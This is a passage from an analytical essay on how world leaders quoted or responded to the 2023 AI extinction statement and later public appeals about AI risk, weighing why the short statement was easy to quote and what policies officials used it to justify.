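His speech also shows that summaries can mislead. Digital Watch put him under the heading "Existential threat?", next to Netanyahu and Dowden, and quoted him saying that it can "often seem like society has lost control". He was describing a popular fear, which he argued against in the next sentences.

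### Vestager and von der Leyen

Neither Netanyahu nor Abela mentioned the extinction statement, so they may not have known of it. Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the European Commission responsible for digital policy and competition, almost certainly knew of it. The BBC interviewed her about AI and human extinction in June 2023, within weeks of the statement.

Vestager said that the risk might exist but was unlikely to materialise. According to Global Government Forum's *AI could deny vulnerable citizens public services, fears EU chief*, she was more worried that AI would judge people by their race, gender or address when they applied for a mortgage or help from social services. She wanted to make sure that applicants would be "seen as who they are". She also thought that regulation had to be global, but that leaders should not expect a UN approach soon. Guterres spoke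 in favour of a UN agency that same month.

An unlikely danger can be as important as a common one, and Sunak would argue in October that its consequences could still justify action. Vestager's ranking makes more sense as a claim about timing. Banks and public authorities were already using software to assess people. The EU was considering a bill that could address this, but nobody had a comparable bill for a system that escapes human control.

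Three months later von der Leyen told the European Parliament about the risk of extinction and did not mention discrimination by AI. The two women did not contradict each other, since a risk can be both real and unlikely, but their remarks would have given a listener very different ideas of what the Commission was worried about.

By April 2024 Vestager was taking existential risk more seriously. In a lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which J. Robert Oppenheimer once directed, she compared AI at length with the atomic bomb. In *Speech by Executive Vice President Vestager on technology and politics*, Vestager (2024) asked how people should channel a technology with "the power to both serve and destroy us". She called the debate about existential risk "certainly a debate worth having", but said it should not distract anyone from present risks, because these too "are existential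 to humans". Her examples were again mortgages, university places and medical treatment, along with mass surveillance and predictive policing, in which the police target people for what an algorithm predicts they will do.

She later explained the order of priorities in an interview for Axios' *AI is repeating A-bomb's story, says EU tech overseer* (2024), saying that starting with the "individual existential threats" would give people a much better chance against the dangers to humanity as a whole. This is a better argument than the one from likelihood. A government that has learned to inspect a lender's algorithm has trained staff, legal powers and some practice in getting information from companies, all of which would help with a more dangerous system.

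It is less clear how much they would help with loss of control. An inspector can check a lending algorithm for bias by comparing its decisions on similar past applicants, but a test for loss of control has to predict what a system would do in a situation that has never occurred. Taking the two jobs in Vestager's order also assumes there is time to do one after the other. Governments could do both at once, as the Center for AI Safety had recommended from the start.

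Vestager's conclusions about institutions were as ambitious as von der Leyen's. She compared the moment to 1955, just before governments founded the IAEA, and said that only universal governance could guarantee safe AI, even if it meant working with governments "we fundamentally disagree with". She reached this position without relying on the extinction statement, while giving priority to concerns such as the use of AI in mortgage decisions.

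### The White House, 30 May to 1 June 2023

American officials had to respond to the warning on the day it appeared. The subject had already come up at a White House briefing that spring, when Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted to the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, a researcher's prediction that, without an indefinite pause in AI development, "literally everyone on Earth will die". The Independent reported that she chuckled, as did several others in the room, and told Doocy that his delivery was "quite something". Krueger wrote about this laughter in New Scientist the month before the statement.

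Near the end of a White House press briefing on 30 May 2023, a reporter said that a group of experts now considered AI an extinction risk "right up there with nuclear war and a pandemic", and asked whether President Biden agreed (The White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023).

Jean-Pierre did not answer yes or no. She called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said the country must mitigate its risks before it can seize its opportunities. She mentioned a recent White House meeting where Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris reminded chief executives that they must make sure their products are safe before release. She then said she knew of a letter that had gone out that day "from Elon Musk and CEOs", and that she would let the public read it.

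Musk had signed the pause letter in March but not the extinction statement, and Jean-Pierre had probably confused the two. Her description also left out the professors, who made up a large share of the signatories. She did use the statement's verb, "mitigate", but the sentence sounds like a prepared line about AI policy in general. The Center for AI Safety later cited her answer as evidence that the statement had affected top leaders' thinking. The transcript gives little support for that claim, because she seems to have had only a vague idea of who had signed.

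The next day another reporter asked John Kirby whether the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and defence policy, took the warning seriously. The reporter called the Center the "Center for Artificial Intelligence Security". Kirby, the Council's spokesman, replied that the administration had taken the promise and the challenges of AI seriously since coming into office, and ended, "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously" (The White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and National Security Council Coordinator*, 2023).

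Kirby's remark was the closest the Biden administration came to endorsing the statement that week. But "this" could refer to the warning or to AI in general, which was the subject of most of his answer. The question came between one about the Vatican's efforts to end the war in Ukraine and one about corruption allegations against Biden, so he had little reason to choose his words about extinction carefully.

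On 1 June 2023, Biden told graduates of the US Air Force Academy that he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office (Biden, 2023, *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy*). "Some are very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning", he said, and he called this "an incredible opportunity, but a lot to deal with".

Biden, like Guterres eleven days later, reported other people's alarm without adopting it. But Biden relied on a private conversation, even though a public warning signed by hundreds of people had appeared two days earlier. The concern he passed on, that AI could overtake human planning, was also milder than that warning. A machine could do so without harming anyone, as calculators have overtaken human arithmetic. Biden did not discuss the frightening part, which is what a system that plans better than people might do with that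 ability. He used the phrase "existential threat" once in the speech, to describe climate change.

### Harris in London, 1 November 2023

Harris addressed existential risk more directly than Biden had. She spoke at the American embassy in London on the first day of the AI Safety Summit, which she attended the next day. *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) describes cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and biological weapons designed by AI "that could endanger the lives of millions". She said people often called these the existential threats of AI because they could endanger "the very existence of humanity". She called the threats profound and said they demanded global action.

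She then applied the word "existential" more broadly. When a faulty algorithm removes an old man from his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and about the family of a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She also suggested that disinformation was existential for democracy. She concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum" of risk, to individuals, communities and institutions as well as to humanity.

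The argument depends on two meanings of "existential". In "existential risk" it implies a permanent loss for all humanity, while in Harris's questions it means something closer to "devastating". An innocent man in prison has suffered a terrible injustice, but a court can release him, and the rest of the world goes on. If the word covers both cases, officials need another word for disasters nobody could recover from, and it becomes harder to discuss how much effort those disasters deserve.

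Harris was right to say that present harms "feel existential" to many people, and losing healthcare can kill. She needed to play on the word "existential" only because the summit's host had defined safety so narrowly. Her claim that present harms also demand action does not depend on the wordplay.

She also did not explain how either of her examples could end humanity. An attack that endangers millions is a catastrophe, but it leaves billions of people alive. She did not mention loss of control, the danger Sunak had warned about when he quoted the extinction statement six days earlier.

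Harris nevertheless went further than Sunak on regulation. She announced an American AI Safety Institute and said that an order Biden had signed that week would require developers to give the government their safety test results. She called the companies' voluntary promises only "an initial step", saying history had shown that without strong oversight some technology companies put profit before people's safety. She wanted Congress to legislate swiftly, while Sunak, who had read out the warning in full, did not want to rush. This suggests that quoting the statement did not reliably indicate how firmly a government meant to act.

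In her Princeton lecture, five months after Harris's speech, Vestager used the word "existential" in almost the same way. She may have borrowed this use from Harris or arrived at it independently. Both wanted to keep the urgency the word had acquired in 2023 and apply some of it to older concerns about discrimination and rights.

### Vance and Trump

The American position changed when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order on AI. On 11 February his vice president, JD Vance, spoke at the Paris summit, a successor to the meeting at Bletchley Park. He said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

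Vance neither mentioned nor disputed the possibility that AI might threaten human survival, but he gave a reason to distrust people who raised it. He said that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. European critics of von der Leyen had voiced the same suspicion, but they wanted stricter rules on present harms, while Vance wanted fewer rules altogether.

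In May 2026 Vance spoke at the Air Force Academy, where Biden had talked about scientists' fears three years earlier. Air Force Times' *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision-making to AI* (2026) reports that he urged the graduates not to "submit" to AI and to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision makers in war. This is close to the concern about human agency that Guterres raised in June 2023, but Vance presented it as a matter of an officer's character. An officer's resolve would be of limited use if commanders had already bought weapons that act faster than a person can.

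In September 2026, Trump played down the danger and argued that existing safeguards were sufficient, as Slodkowski reported. Britain's AI Security Institute had found major gaps in the safeguards built into every leading model it had tested, though he may have meant other safeguards. On 16 September, shortly after Trump's remarks, Guterres and von der Leyen both cited the developers' concerns again.

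## Why a sentence with no scenario was easy to quote

The extinction statement was one of many public appeals about AI. The pause letter came two months earlier, and at least five more appeals with well-known signatories had followed by November 2026. Von der Leyen, Dowden and Sunak all read the extinction statement aloud within about six weeks in 2023. No head of government or of an international organisation appears to have read out any of the other appeals.

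There are at least five plausible explanations, and they predict different things:

- The statement is short enough to read aloud in about ten seconds. If this is why leaders quoted it, they should also have quoted other appeals of the same length.
- It asks for nothing specific. Leaders should then quote appeals that leave them free to choose a policy, and answer or reject appeals that make a demand.
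- The signatories include people who run the companies building the technology. Leaders should then mention the makers of AI when they introduce the quotation, and rely on them again when they cite something else.
- It compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, for which governments already have institutions. Leaders who quote it should go on to propose something like the World Health Organization or the IAEA.
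- It appeared a few months before several big speeches and a summit that needed a reason. The quotations should then cluster around those events and stop afterwards, even though the words stayed the same.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Two ideas from outside AI help explain why leaving things out can be an advantage. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that judges who disagree about the deepest questions of law can still decide cases together because they agree on who should win, and perhaps on a modest reason for it, without settling the theory behind it. In ordinary politics, people can similarly agree to protect an endangered species because they think nature has rights, because they worry about ecosystems, or because the species might one day yield a medicine. Sunstein thought this silence about theory saved time, spared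 the losing side from hearing that its deepest beliefs were wrong, and left everybody free to learn more later.

Sunstein was mainly interested in people who agree on a concrete result but disagree about abstract principles. He treated separately the reverse case, where people accept a general principle, such as free speech, but disagree about what it requires. The extinction statement fits both cases. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk should be a priority, without agreeing on why AI was dangerous or what governments should do. The statement was easier for experts to sign because it gave no reasons, and easier for officials to use because it proposed no measures.

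Eric Eisenberg, a communication scholar, made a related argument in *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984). He pointed out that people in organisations are often vague on purpose, and that it works, though textbooks at the time generally treated clarity as the aim of communication. A university can promise "excellence", for example, and let its physicists and football coaches each assume the promise is about them. Vagueness also lets a speaker deny an unwelcome interpretation later, and listeners who already trust the speaker tend to fill in the gaps favourably.

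Leaders did differ in how they described the danger in 2023. Sunak linked the statement to loss of control, while von der Leyen named no cause. Hendrycks's wish to unite people who disagreed about risks and remedies suggests that the Center for AI Safety had something like Eisenberg's strategy in mind. However, both ideas better explain why a diverse group would agree to a sentence than why a prime minister would read it out.

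### What a scenario would have cost

Suppose the Center had described a route to extinction in five steps, and each of 350 potential signatories had an 80% chance of accepting any given step. If they judged the steps independently and signed only if they accepted all five, about 115 would have signed (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The real loss would have been smaller, because people who accept one step are more likely to accept the next. But as long as people had to agree with the whole text, each extra step could only have reduced the number of signatures.

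A critic of a scenario needs to refute only one necessary step. The extinction statement covers every possible route, so it is much harder to refute. If there were three independent routes to extinction, each with a 1% chance, the total risk would be about 3%. Ruling out one route would reduce the total to about 2%, which would not refute the statement.

Giving reasons can attract opponents, as it did for the pause letter. The extinction statement also had many critics, but it had no footnotes for them to dispute. The pause letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, to support the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. Within days the paper's listed authors published a reply. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media,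 but objected to what they saw as fearmongering about imaginary digital minds, and wanted regulators to concentrate on what companies were already doing.

The drawback of leaving out a scenario is that readers can't check it, and some will suspect that there isn't one. In a report on the day of the statement's launch, Roose noted that researchers who feared large disruptions from AI "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen".

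### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is about 590 words long without its notes and would take more than four minutes to read aloud. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They also listed seven longer-term policies, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI. This list resembles the long menu of interventions that Hendrycks wanted to avoid.

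Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak all signed. The Future of Life Institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures. A few DeepMind researchers signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not, and Roose reported few signatures from the leading laboratories. Some signatures were false. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that the letter had leaked early and that somebody had "maliciously" added names.

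The organisers also admitted that not all the signatories agreed with them "a hundred percent". For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked early signatories about their motives. Many doubted that a six-month pause would happen or do much good, and relatively few shared the more apocalyptic fears in the letter. Plenty of people will evidently sign a demand they don't fully believe in, so an appeal can attract a diverse group without being vague. But its supporters, and any politician who quotes it, may then have to explain how their own views differ from it.

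In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act responded to the letter with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). Their parties ranged from the Greens to the conservative ECR group. They shared some of the signatories' concerns and disagreed with the "more alarmist statements", but they agreed with the letter's "core message", which they described as the need for "significant political attention".

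"Pause Giant AI Experiments" mainly called for companies to pause training their largest models. The twelve politicians did not say whether they supported this. They asked for attention to AI instead, which made their message similar to the extinction statement the Center published six weeks later.

Even so, their reply was more substantial than a quotation. They promised to write rules for foundation models into the AI Act, and asked von der Leyen and President Biden to convene a global summit on AI. They said the sudden spread of powerful AI had made them rethink, so they might well have wanted the new rules without the letter. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading the Parliament's work on the Act, called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist", according to Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation*.

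Two officials outside the Parliament were more dismissive, though neither named the letter. On 18 June 2023 the European commissioner Thierry Breton said that "now is not the time to press the pause button". He thought Europe should act quickly, because clear rules would give start-ups the legal certainty they needed to innovate. He was about to fly to San Francisco to talk to Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman about voluntary compliance. A pause would have directly affected both men's companies.

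Dowden's General Assembly speech that September offers the closest comparison between the two appeals. He said that despite "the entreaties we saw from some experts earlier in the year", almost certainly a reference to the pause letter, he did not believe "we can hold back the tide". A few minutes later he read out the extinction statement and warned governments not to ignore the "expert consensus" behind it.

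Some experts, including Bengio, Russell and Yi Zeng, had signed both appeals. Dowden rejected one appeal that Bengio had signed, quoted the other, and praised the British taskforce for recruiting him, citing his expertise as a reason to trust the government. Dowden had no general objection to alarmed scientists, only to their request in March, which would have required someone to stop what they were doing.

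### Later appeals

On 22 September 2025, the day before the UN General Assembly debate began, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal of about 184 words. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on internationally enforced limits on AI. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported more than 200 initial signatories, including 10 Nobel laureates and scientists from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Former presidents of Colombia, Ireland and Peru also signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

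The demand has a deadline, but the organisers endorsed no specific red line. They gave examples, such as keeping AI away from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and left the definitions to scientists and diplomats. That vagueness probably made it easier for such a varied group to sign. The signatories included Brando Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky, two of the twelve European politicians who found parts of the pause letter alarmist.

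No sitting head of government appears to have quoted the Red Lines call, and governments do not seem to have reached the agreement its signatories requested. But two of them, Bengio and Maria Ressa, later gained influence as co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

A month later, the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which at 30 words is the appeal most similar in form to the extinction statement. In a short preamble, the organisers said they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence, much as the Center for AI Safety had said about severe risks in 2023. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the new statement as building on its 2023 statement. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the launch to 22 October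 2025.

Unlike the 2023 statement, a later one called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names supporters ranging from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, but no head of a leading AI company. More than 134,000 people had signed by the time the Future of Life Institute updated its list, but no head of government appears to have quoted the later statement.

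Russell, who signed, seemed slightly uncomfortable with the word "prohibition". He told the organisers that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures. That distinction is defensible, since the ban would lift once developers met the conditions, but a president who quoted the statement would have to explain it at a press conference.

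Employees of the AI companies made their own appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in July 2026. It is about 160 words long and had 1,386 signatories, including senior executives. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they wanted the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case it became necessary. They did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Unlike the extinction statement, their appeal outlines a scenario, in which companies automate AI research and progress then becomes too fast for people to understand or control the results. One signatory added the reservation that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

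Gottheimer (2026), a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, endorsed this appeal within a week in a press release, *STATEMENT*. Von der Leyen's call that September to "pace the frontier" sounds similar, but she seems to have taken the phrase from Dario Amodei, not the employees.

The Center for AI Safety's later appeal, *The MisAnthropic Statement* (18 November 2026), had a much narrower target. In 69 words, it accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had "joined" the signatories. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86* that the Center had led the effort and that there were more than 1,000 signatories.

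This appeal is an even clearer case of people agreeing for different reasons. The signatories include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who fears that superintelligence will kill everyone; Guillaume Verdon, who became known for wanting to accelerate AI; and Émile Torres, who had argued against the extinction statement. Baburam Bhattarai, the former Prime Minister of Nepal, signed both this appeal and the extinction statement. But no serving leader appears to have quoted the appeal in the two and a half weeks after its launch. A minister who did so would be taking sides against a named company, and the British government, for instance, depends on that company for voluntary access to models.

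The table compares the six appeals. The number in brackets is the length of the sentence that contains the main request or conclusion.

| Appeal | Words | What the signatories wanted | AI company staff who signed | Response by officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | about 590 (23) | a halt of at least six months to training the largest models | few from the leading laboratories | twelve European politicians replied; Breton and Dowden rejected a pause |
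| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 22 (22) | priority for reducing the risk | heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | three leaders quoted it in full; Guterres paraphrased it |
| Red Lines call, September 2025 | about 184 (26) | an international agreement by the end of 2026 | some senior staff | two members of the European Parliament signed; no known quotation by a leader |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | 30 (30) | a conditional prohibition | no heads of leading companies named at launch | no known quotation by a leader |
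| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | about 160 (27) | American support for tools to slow AI development | 1,386 employees | a US congressman endorsed it; von der Leyen used a similar phrase |
| MisAnthropic Statement, November 2026 | 69 (24) | rejection of one company's attempt to gain power | a few founders of other companies | no known quotation by a leader |

### How the explanations fare

Brevity explains less than one might expect about why leaders quoted the extinction statement. Leaders who just wanted something short could have quoted any of the six appeals, since each contains a sentence of 22 to 30 words that makes its main point and takes under 15 seconds to read. The pause letter's central demand, for example, is only one word longer than the extinction statement.

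The statement was probably easier to quote because its 22 words were the entire text. Anyone who quotes one sentence of the pause letter can expect questions about the rest, including the passage about "nonhuman minds" that might eventually "replace us". Von der Leyen, Dowden and Sunak did not run that risk when they quoted the statement, and nobody could accuse them of quoting selectively.

The statement's lack of a demand explains more than its lack of a scenario. The signatories of the pause letter had asked for something, so officials answered them, and mostly said no. Christina Boswell's *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), a study of immigration policy in Britain, Germany and the European Commission, found that governments use research to decide what to do, but also to lend authority to policies they already prefer. The extinction statement suited the second use because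 an official could cite it alongside almost any policy without contradicting the signatories. An official announcing new supercomputers would have found it much more awkward to quote the Superintelligence statement approvingly.

But a demand does not always deter leaders. Von der Leyen took up Amodei's call to pace the frontier within four days, though it asked for a change in how companies develop AI. Amodei runs one of those companies, and his call left the timing and details open. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, observed that Altman, Musk and Hassabis had backed the idea while "stopping short of helping sketch out the details". So how much a demand requires of an official may matter more than whether a statement makes one.

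The involvement of AI's makers is the best supported of the five explanations. Von der Leyen and Dowden both introduced the quotation by mentioning AI developers, and Sunak cited the developers' warnings as one of his two reasons for acting. Guterres mentioned the developers first in his paraphrase. Leaders also kept relying on the makers when they didn't quote the 22-word statement, as von der Leyen did at the G20 in 2023 and again in 2026. A warning from people who profit from a technology is surprising, and it is hard to dismiss them as ignorant, although critics can dismiss them as self-interested.

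Signatures from a few employees do not seem to be enough to get leaders to quote a statement. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security signed the Red Lines call, but leaders did not quote it. This suggests that the names of chief executives carried unusual weight in 2023, perhaps because politicians such as Sunak had already met them.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, which asked them to do nothing, after declining to sign the letter asking them to stop training their largest models. They probably signed because the statement made no demand, so the effect of their signatures is hard to separate from the effect of the missing demand. The omission may have made the statement easier to quote both by attracting the signatories who impressed politicians and by leaving politicians free to choose their own measures.

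There is less evidence that the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war made the sentence easy to quote. If the comparison had led officials to think of existing institutions, the obvious models would have been the World Health Organization and the IAEA. Von der Leyen and Sunak both chose the IPCC, which deals with climate change, a danger the statement did not mention. Guterres favoured an agency like the IAEA, but OpenAI had separately proposed one. The comparison also failed to help a similar appeal. In February 2024 the Elders, a group of former world leaders, published an open letter with the Future of Life Institute about the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. It gained 2,672 signatories, but no serving leader is known to have read it out as a warning about AI.

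The comparison to pandemics and nuclear war did make the extinction statement memorable. Newspapers put nuclear war in their headlines, and Guterres kept it in his paraphrase when he dropped pandemics. The pause letter also made comparisons, but in a footnote. It listed human cloning, changes to the human germline, research that makes viruses more dangerous, and eugenics. Societies had restricted or stopped all of these, so an official who accepts them as precedents is partway to accepting a ban.

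Timing explains when leaders quoted the statement better than why they chose it. The three full quotations came when von der Leyen was promoting a bill and the British government was promoting a summit. The text has not changed since, so its wording cannot explain why the quotations stopped. But the pause letter was available for the same speeches, and Dowden rejected it in his. The Red Lines campaign had worse timing, even though it launched at the General Assembly. It launched the day before the debate, when most leaders' speeches would have been nearly finished, whereas von der Leyen's staff had three and a half months to find the extinction statement.

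Leaders might also have stopped quoting the statement because it was no longer new and, by 2026, they had more specific material. The letter that Andy Burnham read out in November described how things could go wrong, so a leader can quote a warning that explains how the harm would happen. AI makers had also begun addressing governments directly. Several spoke at the UN in September 2026, where Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). A leader who had just heard this from Amodei would have little need to quote the 2023 statement, which Amodei had signed.

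Politics had also changed, which weakens any comparison between 2023 and later years. The Red Lines and Superintelligence campaigners were appealing to governments that had largely turned to growth and competition. AAP News' *'Wait and see': PM unfazed by Trump call to let AI rip* reported that in September 2026 Trump rejected calls for countries to rein in AI together, while the Australian Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, continued to press for guardrails. Leaders at the UN that month called for restraint in the race to superintelligence but did not adopt the prohibition. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed their calls but wanted "practical solutions" (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*). The Superintelligence statement might have done better in the autumn of 2023, but it is hard to imagine Sunak reading out a call for a prohibition in a speech against rushing to regulate.

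The three quotations are not fully independent evidence either. Dowden and Sunak belonged to the same government and may have shared speechwriters or briefing notes. Dowden's staff had known about the statement since May, but they could have taken the sentence from von der Leyen's speech, which she gave nine days before his. At the extreme, one person's decision to use the statement could explain all three quotations. Nobody has searched every parliament's records for the other appeals, so some blanks in the table may be wrong.

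Six appeals are far too few to separate five explanations statistically, especially since the extinction statement is the only one with every supposed advantage. The comparison within Dowden's speech is the most informative, because the speaker, the audience and the political moment are the same. It favours the explanation that the statement was easy to quote because it made no demand, the explanation that it was easy to quote because AI makers had signed it, or both. A better test would need a one-sentence appeal from 2023 that the same chief executives had signed and that asked governments to do something difficult, but there was none.

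## What officials used the statement to justify, and whether it supports that

Guterres, von der Leyen, Dowden and Sunak each cited the experts' warning and then presented their own plans, several of which predated the warning.

| Speaker | Date in 2023 | Form | How the speaker described the source | What the speaker announced or promoted next | Planned before 30 May 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
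| Guterres | 12 June | paraphrase | "scientists and experts", above all the developers | Global Digital Compact; an advisory body on AI | Compact: yes. Advisory body: probably |
| von der Leyen | 13 September | verbatim | "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" | AI Act; a global expert panel; supercomputers for start-ups | Act: yes. Panel and supercomputer offer: no known earlier plan of hers |
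| Dowden | 22 September | verbatim | "hundreds of AI developers, experts and academics" | the November summit; a permanent Taskforce | Taskforce: yes, but not its permanence. Summit: no known earlier plan |
| Sunak | 26 October | verbatim | "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts" | no rush to regulate; AI Safety Institute; expert panel; a supercomputer | Reliance on existing regulators and supercomputer: yes. Institute and panel: no known earlier plan |

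The extinction statement can't have prompted the AI Act, because von der Leyen had already promised legislation on AI in her 2019 programme, the Political Guidelines, as she reminded the Parliament. Sunak's supercomputer was not a response to the statement either, since the Treasury had put about £900 million towards a supercomputer and computing for AI research in its March 2023 Budget. The summit, the institute and the two panels did come after the statement, but ChatGPT might have led to all of them without the statement.

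Officials also used the statement to justify different measures. Von der Leyen quoted it and asked for a binding law as soon as possible. Sunak quoted it 43 days later and declined to rush into legislation. Both also promised new expert bodies and more computing power. The statement is compatible with both positions on legislation, so it can't justify either by itself. Each leader added a claim that did not come from the signatories. Von der Leyen said that the window for guiding AI was narrowing, and Sunak said that nobody can write sensible laws about something they don't understand.

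### Three uses of expert knowledge

Christina Boswell's work on immigration policy offers a way to sort these uses. *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2008) distinguishes three ways expert knowledge can serve a government body. It can shape policy, when officials learn something and act on it. It can lend authority to an institution, which looks more competent when people see it consulting experts. Or it can support a position that officials already hold, usually one that is contested.

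Boswell also proposed signs for telling the three uses apart. Officials who want knowledge to improve a policy examine the findings closely and don't much care whether anyone notices. Officials who want authority for their institution make their use of the findings widely known. Those defending a position pick out and publicise the findings that support it.

These tests suit research departments better than speeches. Speeches are public by nature, and a minister who really had changed course because of a warning would probably mention it too, so we can infer little from publicity here. The extinction statement also has hardly any details for an official to take an interest in. The classifications below are therefore provisional, and internal papers could overturn any of them.

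Guterres mainly used the warning to lend authority to the UN. Because the Secretariat cannot legislate, it is what Boswell calls a political organisation, one that people judge more by its words and decisions than by its results. Guterres admitted in the same briefing that states and international organisations found it difficult to compete with the platforms "from the scientific and technical point of view". Repeating the developers' warning and promising a scientific board with two AI experts helped to cover that weakness. If UN drafts showed that the advisory body's remit or timetable changed after 30 May, the warning would count as having shaped policy.

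Von der Leyen's use of the statement to support the AI Act is the clearest case of an official citing it for a position she already held. Boswell expected this use where a policy is contested and its opponents accept that evidence should settle the argument. The Act was contested, but the second condition was only partly met, because much of the resistance concerned European competitiveness, which has little to do with scientists' warnings about extinction. The statement is more likely to have shaped her proposal for an expert panel, but she had already proposed the panel in New Delhi, without the quotation, three days before she quoted the statement. A Commission memo that cited the statement as a reason to add duties for the largest models would change the classification of the AI Act case.

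Dowden cited the statement to lend authority to the summit and the Taskforce. He named some of the people the Taskforce had brought together, including Yoshua Bengio, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The summit is the measure most likely to have resulted from the statement, since the government announced it eight days after the statement was published and mentioned the experts' warning in the announcement. The date of the first Downing Street paper proposing a summit would largely settle whether it did. If that paper was written in early May, the statement only supplied a good argument for a decision already taken.

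Sunak's quotation of the statement lent authority to the new institute and to his government, which he said was "doing far more than other countries to keep you safe". But it did not support his refusal to rush to regulate, a position his government had held since March. If expert knowledge shaped the institute's design, the statement is a less likely source than the analysis of AI risks that the government published that morning, which included an assessment by the intelligence services. Minutes showing that officials chose the institute's first tests to address the signatories' fears would count against this.

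One use can serve several purposes. Boswell (2020), in *The return of the expert*, found all three purposes in the British government's reliance on scientists during the Covid pandemic. She also found a fourth, which she compared to an insurance policy because ministers could blame the advice if things went wrong. The extinction statement would serve this fourth purpose poorly because the signatories recommended no measure, so ministers could not blame them if one failed.

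### What the arithmetic can and cannot decide

If there is a 1% chance that AI kills everybody, the expected loss is 80 million lives (1% of 8 billion), roughly the death toll of the Second World War. A government that accepts the 1% figure has a good reason to give the problem some priority.

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) defends this kind of reasoning in *Big bang, low bar*, arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a crude upper bound on an acceptable risk to the whole species, Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. A 1% risk is 100,000 times higher. Price concedes that people could abuse this rule by inventing disasters, but replies that the probabilities given for AI are "very far from tiny".

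This is enough to justify "a global priority", but not to choose between a licence, an institute and a panel, because that choice depends on how much of the 1% each would remove.

Two possible routes to extinction are that a system escapes control inside the company building it, or that a terrorist uses a released model to design a virus. To use invented numbers, requiring a licence before a company trains a very large model might reduce the first risk by 20% and the second by 5%. Having an institute test finished models just before release might reduce the first by 5% and the second by 20%. This pattern is plausible because a test before release comes too late for a system that has already escaped.

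If the whole risk lies in the first route, the licence saves 16 million expected lives and the institute 4 million, and the figures are reversed if it lies in the second. A government that thinks the two routes equally likely expects either option to save 10 million lives, so these figures give it no reason to prefer one.

In this example, a panel can be valuable even though it saves nobody directly. If it correctly identifies the route before the government commits to a measure, the government can pick the right one and save 16 million people instead of 10 million. The panel's information is then worth 6 million lives, but it is worth nothing if the government can afford both measures.

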